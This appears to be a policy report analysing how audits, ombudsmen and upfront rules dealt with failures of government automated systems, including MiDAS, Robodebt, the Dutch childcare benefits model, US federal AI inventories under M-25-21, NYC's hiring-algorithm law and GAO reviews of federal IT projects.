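| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2013 | July 2015 with manual processing; online from July 2016 | Risk model in use from 2013 |
| Early warnings | Appeals backlog peaked in April 2015 | Staff concerns in early 2016; many public complaints by the end of the year | Parents' complaints before August 2017 |
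| First major outside review | State auditor, February 2016 | Ombudsman, April 2017 | National Ombudsman, August 2017 |
| Halt | Agency promised human checks in fall 2015 | November 2019 | No single date; a minister resigned in 2019 |
| Redress | Refunds by 2017; settlement in 2022 | Settlement and cancelled debts in 2020 | Incomplete in February 2024 |

### Michigan's auditors arrived late

Michigan falsely accused up to 40,000 workers of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020), a union newspaper article. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that its MiDAS system had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

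The Michigan Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016, 28 months after the system launched. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges had sided with the agency only 21% of the time. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain its fraud accusations better.

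These findings were useful, and the agency broadly agreed with the February audit. But FOX 17 had been reporting for about a year on innocent people accused of fraud, and the agency had said in fall 2015 that staff would start double-checking the computer's findings. The agency also had the appeals figures long before the auditors published them, and anyone there who had looked into why it was losing appeals so often might have found the problem.

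Auditors later criticized the same software for nearly the opposite reason. They found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low 49.4% of the time and might have missed $840 million as a result, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Both findings can be true because a badly programmed system can accuse innocent people and undercharge guilty ones. What an audit finds also depends on its objective. Auditors who asked only whether the state was collecting enough money could have overlooked the false accusations, or even encouraged the agency to pursue more people.

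### Australia's Ombudsman looked in time but left the main question open

Australia's Ombudsman was much quicker. According to the Parliament of Australia, his office received 331 complaints about Robodebt between November 2016 and March 2017 and published its report on April 10, nine months after the online system began. The complaints were the kind of fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described, and an independent office responded to them.

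The investigation led to practical improvements. The department's first letters had left out the phone number of the team that could help, and many people did not realize that the system would average their income. During the investigation, the department added the number to its letters, began accepting bank statements as evidence and sent more complicated cases to staff. It also agreed to all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

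On accuracy, though, the Ombudsman was too easily satisfied. He concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to [the department] at the time", but that information was unreliable for anyone whose income the department had averaged. Six of the complainants in his report had received bills totaling A$20,597. After reassessment they owed A$1,717, a drop of 92%. People with inaccurate bills are more likely to complain, so the six were not typical. The Ombudsman asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and learned that it had never tried to estimate this. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample and evaluate the system before expanding it, but he did not call for a halt.

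The report also left open whether averaging was legal. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, later investigated how officials handled that advice. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the inquiry's 2023 findings, says officials withheld the advice when the Ombudsman's office first asked for legal material. A week later they sent it with newer advice that defended averaging as a last resort, and they falsely claimed the plan had changed to meet the earlier concerns.

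In 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offense.

Deception explains only part of the failure, since the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice before it published its report. According to The Canberra Times, his staff did not find the department's legal arguments convincing, and a draft of the report discussed the issue. The acting Ombudsman removed that passage because he could not reach a clear view. He could have asked for outside legal advice but did not. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that he later told the inquiry he should have referred the matter to a tribunal. A right to records as strong as GAO's would not have fixed this, because the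 office already had the most important document and did not act on it.

On March 8, 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, though an appeal would have made the issue public. Because the tribunal did not publish rulings of that kind, the department could comply in that one case and keep using averaged data in everyone else's.

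The inquiry concluded that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good". Ministers and officials cited the investigation for years as evidence that the system was sound. An audit that misses the main fault can be worse than no audit if officials can use it to dismiss critics.

A follow-up report had the same weakness. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the recommendations. A draft had included a section on legality, but the head of Human Services persuaded the new Ombudsman to remove it, arguing that it could influence a pending lawsuit. Two days before the department head received the final report, government lawyers had advised that the woman suing had good prospects of winning. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the department head did not pass this advice on.

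Lawsuits by welfare recipients finally forced the government to address whether income averaging was lawful. After a second suit began in June 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave advice on the question in September. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November. The Canberra Times reports that the scheme had wrongly taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and that the government settled with its victims for A$1.2 billion. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but it cost a net A$565 million.

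The Ombudsman's report came out in April 2017, 31 months before the halt. Assuming the recoveries were spread evenly from July 2015, stopping when the report came out would have spared people about A$450 million. After-the-fact review could therefore have prevented more than half of the financial harm, though it came too late for the first victims.

### Dutch parents waited for years

The Dutch National Ombudsman also identified a serious problem fairly early, in August 2017, when he criticized the tax office's treatment of 232 families caught up in a single fraud investigation and recommended compensation. He was right about those families, but he did not examine the risk model or establish how many other parents were in the same position. The government did not agree to compensate the 232 families until late 2019.

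Uncovering the scale of the harm took persistent work by outsiders. One member of parliament told DutchNews (2021) that the work had taken three years, almost full time, with another member and two journalists. They used parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. A parliamentary committee then questioned officials under oath and published the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) in December. The cabinet resigned the following month.

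The courts did not help Dutch parents as lawsuits had helped Australians. The highest administrative court accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law until 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been "blind" to the injustice, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, began testing individual government algorithms only after the affair.

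Tens of thousands of parents were accused of fraud. Many were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). One couple was still trying to get their children back from foster care, a separation that late payments cannot undo even if they cover the family's financial losses.

Auditors and ombudsmen were not the first to expose the full fault in any of the three countries. In Michigan, claimants and reporters exposed the problem before the auditor did. In Australia, frontline staff, claimants, advocacy groups and a tribunal member all identified the problem with averaging before the Ombudsman reported. The Dutch Ombudsman came closest, but he saw only a small part of the problem.

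### Would an upfront check have caught the fault?

In Michigan, a very small test would probably have exposed the problem. Staff could have run MiDAS on old claims before launch and investigated a few of the people it accused. If 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, the chance that five picked at random would all be correct is less than one in 500,000. Requiring a person to confirm every accusation would also have helped, if staff had time to look properly. The US Constitution already required the state to give people notice and a fair chance to respond before taking their money, but it did not specify how to test software.

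Australia is a harder case for supporters of upfront checks, because officials did carry them out. In 2014, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of the amounts differed. Some of the averaged figures may have been too low or only slightly wrong, but officials should have stopped the project until they had checked. The legal advice that year was another clear warning.

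A trial of the manual process followed in 2015. About 60% of people in the trial did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than was assumed in the budget. The department used averaging in those cases. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from reaching her. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee did not mention averaging and said the way the department assessed income would not change.

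Another test would have achieved little in Australia, because the people who wanted the savings controlled what happened to the results. It would have been better to require that someone outside the two departments see the legal advice and the test results and have the power to say no. The inquiry recommended a similar check for legal risks, under which any advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation would go to the cabinet with the proposal.

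M-25-21 would have left a similar gap, since its reviewers have no veto. The memorandum might not have applied to Robodebt or MiDAS, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An agency might therefore have to test a machine-learning model that flags suspicious claims, but not a simpler program that sends out bills.

An impact assessment of the Dutch system could have identified nationality as an input and checked whether the model singled out families unfairly. That might have changed which parents came under suspicion, but it would not have softened the repayment rules, which came from how officials and judges read the law. A check on the whole process, including what happened to a family after a high score, would have been more likely to expose the harm than a test of the model alone.

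### What known failures cannot show

These cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often auditing works. Suppose agencies launch 100 faulty systems. Auditors catch 60 early enough to be fixed quietly, and the other 40 become scandals. Someone who studied only the scandals would wrongly conclude that auditors never act in time.

The evidence on upfront checks has the same problem. When a test persuades an agency to abandon a bad model, there are no victims, no lawsuit and usually no inquiry. The public knows about Australia's ignored 2014 test only because the scheme went ahead and failed.

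Governments eager to find fraud also used all three systems to demand money from people on benefits. Officials may respond more readily to a warning about a faulty medical tool, because it brings in no revenue and its victims may attract more public sympathy.

To estimate how often audits prevent harm, researchers would need to choose a set of systems before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could follow each one for several years and record whether a test, an auditor, a complaint or a court first revealed its faults.

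## Have agencies met the upfront requirements that already exist?

Testing before launch would probably have exposed the faults in Michigan's fraud-detection system, but a testing requirement protects people only if agencies follow it. M-25-21 set a deadline of April 3, 2026 for the high-impact AI that agencies were already using. Agencies had known roughly what to expect since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued similar practices.

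### What happened at the April 2026 deadline?

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and checked the inventories that agencies posted that month.

| Result | Agency | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Reported compliance | Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that strips out personal information; paused or ended any use that fell short |
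| Reported compliance | Veterans Affairs (VA) | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Reported compliance, with gaps | NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| Met some requirements | State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for two others |
| Removed a label, with gaps | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
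| Removed labels | Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Gave no risk levels | General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration (SBA) | Had nothing to bring into compliance |
| No reply and no updated inventory | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Transportation | Unknown |

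VA has the best record of these agencies. It has more high-impact AI than any other, and it kept 90 of its 94 deployed uses running, with every required field answered for those 90. But VA supplied the answers itself, and they do not cover the chat tools that its inspector general thought might need the same safeguards.

An agency's word is not enough to show that it has met the requirements. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. At the Agriculture Department (USDA), it took an inspector general to establish that the department had missed the deadline.

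The five silent agencies may have done more than they published. But they include Health and Human Services, which had the largest AI inventory in the government, and Justice and DHS, which use AI to identify and investigate people. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because the department had known the date for a year. There was no fine for lateness, so missing the deadline had few consequences for these agencies besides bad press.

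### How much safety information was missing?

More than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. Agencies reported 445 high-impact use cases that year, or 12.3% of the total, according to Brookings. In 2024, under the Biden administration's categories, they reported 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, or 16.5%.

The 85% figure counts every system with at least one blank answer to OMB's nine safeguard questions, so a system missing one answer counts the same as a system missing all nine. An agency may also have run a test without recording it, so the figure doesn't show that 85% of these systems were unsafe, or even untested. Brookings published the figure on April 15, when some agencies were still updating their entries. VA has most of the high-impact uses, so its update alone could have lowered the share considerably.

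Some of the gaps were real, though. When the FBI published its 2025 inventory, it had not finished the required impact assessments for its nine high-impact uses, which included facial recognition and automatic vehicle identification, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Other parts of the Justice Department also described their assessments as in progress, and the department then published no update at the deadline.

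Agencies were also slow to carry out earlier AI rules. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites 2023 research that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI policies of the time.

### How does "principal basis" keep a system outside the rules?

The practices apply only when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Suppose the housing agency stops putting high-scoring applications on hold automatically and has a clerk decide instead. If the clerk checks each family's documents and overrules the model in 40% of cases, the agency could reasonably say the score is not a principal basis for the decision. If the clerk gets through 200 applications a day and agrees with the model 99% of the time, the score determines almost every outcome. The agency could describe either arrangement in its inventory by saying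 that a human reviews the output.

DHS has relied on this reasoning more than most other agencies. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, to extract addresses from records such as warrants. Despite OMB's presumption, DHS determined that ELITE is not high-impact, because it only produces addresses and officers decide what to do with them.

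DHS gave a similar reason for its surveillance towers at the border, which detect moving objects, judge whether they are likely to be people, and alert agents. The department said the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the alerts are the principal basis for where DHS sends armed agents, because nobody could watch the whole border without them. She also argues more broadly that people cannot judge independently once they have seen an AI's output. Taken literally, this would make almost any tool, even a search engine, high-impact if it informed an important decision. Her point about the towers is more convincing, because agents have no other way to find out what the system ignored.

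Agencies across the government placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact," according to FedScoop. Counting those and the 445 high-impact uses, agencies exempted about one in five of 555. The share was much larger at DHS. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted 51 active high-impact uses there in January 2026 and 46 that DHS had exempted, which is 47% of the total.

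Brookings also compared individual use cases across the two administrations, where it could match them by name. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were still labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the high-impact label. Most agencies evidently did not use the new memorandum to relabel everything, but some of the changes involved systems with serious consequences for the people they flag.

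The problem predates M-25-21. Langevin notes that the Biden memorandum also used "principal basis" to define rights-impacting AI. DHS first classified 33% of its 2024 AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then cut the share to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

Changing a label can be legitimate. The two tools that the Energy Department relabeled in April, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, are general office products, and their original high-impact label may have been a mistake. The timing still invites suspicion, because relabeling freed the department from the requirements in the month they took effect.

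Agencies can also disagree about the same kind of tool. ICE labeled its AI resume screener high-impact in January 2026. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management later concluded that such screeners, and AI that checks quality before a job offer, likely fall outside the category. SBA listed no high-impact uses, and its inspector general has since called for better classification, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

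Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would have quickly settled the argument over VA's chat tools. But it would also cover many minor systems, and agencies already struggle to complete the work for the 445 systems now covered.

### Why have agencies used so few waivers?

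Agencies that could not meet a requirement could seek a waiver and had to publish waiver summaries by April 3. Even if a use case is secret, the agency must publish the number of requirements it has waived.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, but the tool did not need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact. Langevin reports that the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., expected to grant none, while DHS had not disclosed whether it had any.

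The missing risk information makes it doubtful that waivers are rare because agencies are meeting the requirements. More likely, agencies use few waivers because each one needs a written risk assessment and yearly recertification, which is more work than the other ways to avoid the requirements. An official who decides that a system was never high-impact has to justify the decision only once, and a system that returns to pilot status is exempt from both the full practices and OMB's nine questions.

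DHS took both of the easier routes in an inventory update it posted in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several of the changes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE took a license plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025, moved it back to pilot status, and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress." ICE did not explain how the tool met the limits on a pilot's scale and duration.

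Waivers may become easier to grant at DHS. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the directive does not override M-25-21. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the waivers need no independent review, have no expiration date and do not have to be disclosed to Congress or the public.

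### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the image to CBP, whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. A false match could lead agents to detain the wrong person.

ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, and DHS classified it as high-impact. Eight months later, in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE listed all the safeguards as in progress, including the testing that should come before deployment. The impact assessment was unfinished, so ICE had not identified the app's potential effects on people. ICE also had not completed an appeal process or a fail-safe. The app had an authorization to operate (ATO).

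None of this broke the April 2026 deadline, which was still more than two months away. Agencies had a year to comply, and ICE started using the app seven weeks into that year. The requirement to test before use did not stop ICE from using the app in the field for eight months without a finished test.

Responsibility for testing was also divided. ICE stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, because CBP owns them. CBP uses technology from a vendor, NEC. Even if CBP had tested the models thoroughly, someone would still have to test them on the hurried photos that agents take in the street.

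DHS policy also calls for a full privacy impact assessment for an app like this one, which collects biometric and location data. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that DHS instead treated a preliminary screening form as sufficient to deploy and expand the app. According to that form, the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

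EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Mobile Fortify was still in use and still high-impact as of an update dated June 12, 2026. DHS now said it had established sufficient protocols to monitor for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it published no monitoring results or error rate. ICE may have done the work between January and June, but an outsider cannot tell whether it improved the app or only changed its answers on the form.

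EconoTimes reports that GAO reviewed the January inventory and found in February that it contained the required information. GAO checked the filing, not the systems, and "in progress" is a permitted answer. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) is more critical, arguing that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI use cases that DHS had kept off its public list without a formal justification.

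DHS also plans to give local police facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not police departments, so DHS would have to impose any safeguards for local officers through its terms of access.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has imposed an upfront requirement on private employers. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars them from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

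The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70 (35 ÷ 50). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. However, a low ratio might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws, so employers have a reason not to publish it.

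*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. But the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool qualifies. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Anyone checking federal agencies faces the same difficulty with the term "principal basis."

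The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Part of the reason was that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Few employers posted notices, which also made complaints a poor way to find violations in hiring.

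The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An after-the-fact audit exposed weak enforcement of an upfront rule, more than two years after enforcement was supposed to begin. The auditors could do this because they knew from the law which documents to look for.

### Do the rules slow useful AI?

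Critics argue that upfront rules delay good systems and generate paperwork. VA's high-impact uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. If such a tool finds cancers that doctors would otherwise miss, each month of delay harms patients, and nobody counts that harm as an effect of the rule.

The paperwork also takes staff. If the seven practices took 200 hours of work per system, VA's 90 deployed uses would need 18,000 hours, or about nine people working full time for a year. A department of VA's size can spare them, but a small agency may have nobody with the skills to do the work. Langevin warns that agencies will therefore protect the public unevenly, with the weakest protection where staff are scarce rather than where risk is low.

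Officials do complain about delay, but often they blame other rules. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told an audience in April that slow buying and security processes usually leave agencies with outdated technology. Brookings interviewed current and former government technologists and found a risk-averse culture that discourages experiments, talent shortages, and problems with funding and procurement. The safeguards for high-impact AI are at most one cause among several, and 88% of reported use cases are exempt from them. The European Union evidently took the burden on business seriously, since it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

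Agencies have kept adopting AI in the meantime. Ueland said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards don't slow adoption, because most such chatbots are not classified as high-impact and the deadline had not yet arrived.

The main reply to the critics is that agencies did stop or change some systems. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards, NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory, and VA pulled back four. No auditor had to find a fault in any of these systems first. DHS also reclassified Answer Engine, an airport security screening aid, as high-impact and published information about its safeguards, although it said an appeal process did not apply.

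Other cases are harder to interpret. By July, ICE had retired its resume screener and Hurricane Score, a model that since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The timing fits the deadline, but DHS gave no reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not been very useful. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool that spotted people in distress in the water. If the rules led to that decision, they could have saved lives or led to more deaths, depending on how well the tool worked. DHS has published nothing that would show how well it did.

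Human oversight may prove the hardest practice to maintain. In October 2026, a USDA technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position can shut down its high-impact systems, seek waivers or hire people. It can also keep a reviewer who approves every AI recommendation, then cite that reviewer as proof that the AI is not the principal basis for the decision.

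## What have decades of audits changed in federal IT projects?

The upfront rules for federal AI are only a few years old, but GAO has been auditing federal IT projects for decades. Federal IT is therefore the longest test of what auditors can achieve when agencies are free to ignore them. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

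### The High-Risk List

Every two years GAO publishes its High-Risk List, which names the areas of government it considers most vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement or most in need of reform. Being on the list carries no penalty for an agency. GAO uses it to draw the attention of Congress and agency heads, and removes an area only after seeing real progress.

GAO added IT acquisitions to its High-Risk List in 2015, after years of reporting that projects ran late, went over budget or delivered little. It added VA health care the same year, partly because of the department's trouble with large IT projects. Both were still on the list ten years later.

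GAO has made more than 1,800 recommendations on IT since 2010, and agencies had yet to carry out 463 of them as of January 2025, according to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025). Agencies had acted on roughly three-quarters, which is a good record for an office that cannot order agencies to act. But this tally counts a rewritten procedure the same as a replaced computer system, and procedures are much easier to change.

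Many of the open recommendations are also not public. GAO (2026) counted 95 for the State Department's chief information officer (CIO), 71 of them too sensitive to publish. A finding that the public cannot read embarrasses an agency less.

### The Federal IT Dashboard, ten years apart

OMB launched the Federal IT Dashboard in 2009 to show the public how hundreds of major IT investments were doing. Each agency's CIO rates the risk that an investment will miss its goals. GAO has twice compared a selection of these ratings with its own assessments of the same investments, in *IT Dashboard* (2016) and *IT Dashboard* (October 2026).

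| | 2016 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Investments assessed | 95 | 53 |
| GAO agreed with the CIO | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
| GAO saw more risk | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
| GAO saw less risk | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |
| Ratings not updated on time | 40 (42%) | 21 (40%) |

The ratings seem to have become more accurate, although GAO chose different investments each time. Nearly all the remaining errors make projects look safer than they are. This could happen without CIOs hiding bad news. If projects tend to get into more trouble as they go on, a rating that nobody has updated will usually be too optimistic.

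Late updates were almost as common in 2026 as in 2016, even though GAO had closed all 25 of its 2016 recommendations as implemented. It closed most of them because an agency had written new rating criteria or procedures. In four of the recommendations, GAO had told agencies to update their ratings as often as OMB required, which was monthly. OMB then dropped the monthly requirement, and GAO closed all four after measuring the agencies against a looser expectation of about two updates a year. One of the four was for the Defense Department, which had not updated three of its 26 ratings in the year GAO checked.

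After its 2026 review, GAO made 17 new recommendations to nine agencies, eight of which had received similar ones in 2016. The Commerce and Defense departments disagreed with the new recommendations, and DHS rejected the one on accuracy (Bracken, 2026, *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*). Agencies may still change their practices after an initial refusal. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected GAO's advice in 2016 but had adopted a suitable process by 2020.

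By the time GAO published the second review, OMB was retiring the Dashboard. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal CIO, had announced this in April 2026 and called the process costly and inefficient. OMB has promised a simpler replacement but has not said when it will be ready.

### How many of the oldest systems have agencies replaced?

GAO's *Information Technology* (2019) named the ten old systems that most needed replacing, out of 65 that auditors had examined. The ten were between eight and 51 years old and cost about $337 million a year to run, according to Nextgov's *2 Agencies Still Behind on Years-Old Legacy IT Recommendations, Watchdog Finds* (2023). Eight of the ten agencies responsible had an incomplete modernization plan or no plan.

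By May 2023, all but two agencies had fully carried out GAO's planning recommendations. Replacing the systems took much longer. As of February 2025, agencies had finished three of the ten modernizations, which FedScoop identifies as those at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department. Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and one had no completion date.

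GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists 11 systems, four of which GAO had already flagged in its 2019 review. Seven of the 11 have known cybersecurity weaknesses. One Defense Department system on the list is 60 years old, and the department had begun to modernize it without a written plan.

GAO had asked OMB nearly a decade earlier to make agencies identify the systems that needed replacing, but OMB had not done so. After years of recommending modernization plans, GAO therefore concluded that agencies needed a binding requirement to write them, and it asked Congress to consider enacting one. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

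### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on October 1, 2013, and failed almost at once. Only six people enrolled on the first day.

Auditors had raised only mild concerns before HealthCare.gov opened. In June 2013, GAO reported that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which was building the site, still had much to do and that nobody could yet tell whether the site would be ready, but GAO made no recommendations. In August, the health department's inspector general warned that CMS had put off a key security decision until September 30, the day before the opening. The decision concerned the data hub, which checked applicants' details against other agencies' records.

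McKinsey consultants had also warned officials that spring that the schedule left too little time for testing. The site also faced an upfront requirement, an authorization to operate (ATO). The head of CMS signed one four days before launch, although security testing was incomplete and the memorandum described the resulting uncertainty as a high risk.

The HealthCare.gov launch went ahead because officials treated the October 1 deadline as fixed. The law required the insurance marketplaces to be running by January 1, 2014, but the health department had chosen October itself. A delay would have embarrassed an administration whose opponents were trying to repeal the law. In a 2016 case study, the inspector general concluded that CMS had missed or failed to act on many warnings.

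A repair team had HealthCare.gov working for most users by December 2013, and about eight million people had chosen a plan through the federal and state marketplaces by the following spring. Most of the harm was delay and wasted money, so even a late repair helped a lot. That was less true of VA's new electronic health record system.

### The Veterans Affairs health record

VA has tried four times since 2001 to replace its electronic health record, which clinicians use to read a patient's history and order care. It abandoned the first three attempts. For the fourth, which began in 2017, VA bought a commercial system from Cerner, which Oracle acquired in June 2022.

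VA's inspector general examined the first site, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, six months before the switch. The inspectors reported that the hospital had too few staff for the transition and that patients might struggle to refill critical prescriptions. VA went live in October 2020 anyway. A staff member later said that about 100 patients a day were coming to the hospital for help with prescriptions, five times as many as before (Case 2022, *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*).

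The inspectors had not foreseen the most serious known fault. Clinicians ordering a scan or an appointment chose a location from a menu, which included some locations that did not match the type of order. When a clinician chose one of these, the new system accepted the signature but sent the order to a holding area called the unknown queue. Hospital staff did not know the queue existed, and the system did not alert the clinician that the order had not been delivered. The old system would have displayed a warning and blocked the signature.

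VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) reports that the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021. VA's clinical reviewers made 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm: 95 minor, 52 moderate and two major. In one of the major cases, a clinician ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized.

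VA's own staff found the fault. One of them reported lost orders four days after the system went live, and in 2021 a VA patient safety team ranked the queue among the most serious risks. The inspector general's report came more than 20 months after that first complaint, too late to protect the first patients.

The inspectors were more useful in checking what VA's leaders said. In April 2022, the program's executive director told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patient. In June, the director told the inspectors that the work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 orders in it that morning.

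VA's deputy secretary accepted both of the report's recommendations but disputed its findings, blaming human error for most unfulfilled orders. The deputy secretary also argued that 77% of the orders were radiology studies that the inspectors should not have counted as unfulfilled. The inspectors disagreed, and about 2,500 unfulfilled orders would remain even without the radiology studies.

VA kept extending the system while auditors were reporting serious problems.

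| Date | What auditors reported | What VA did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Too few staff and risks to prescriptions in Spokane | Went live there in October 2020 |
| February 2021 | VA should postpone new sites until it had dealt with serious test findings | Agreed, and paused new sites later that year |
| March 2022 | VA had resolved only eight of 37 known problems | Went live at four more sites between March and June |
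| July 2022 | Lost orders had harmed patients | Stopped most deployments in April 2023 |
| May 2023 | VA needed better user support and an independent assessment | Agreed with all ten recommendations, but had fully carried out none by August 2026 |

GAO closed its two February 2021 recommendations because VA had no critical or high-severity test findings at later sites. But VA OIG (2024) testified that safety and usability problems VA already knew about remained after the system reached Columbus, Ohio, in April 2022. A site could pass its tests and still be unsafe, because the tests did not cover everything clinicians had learned in Spokane.

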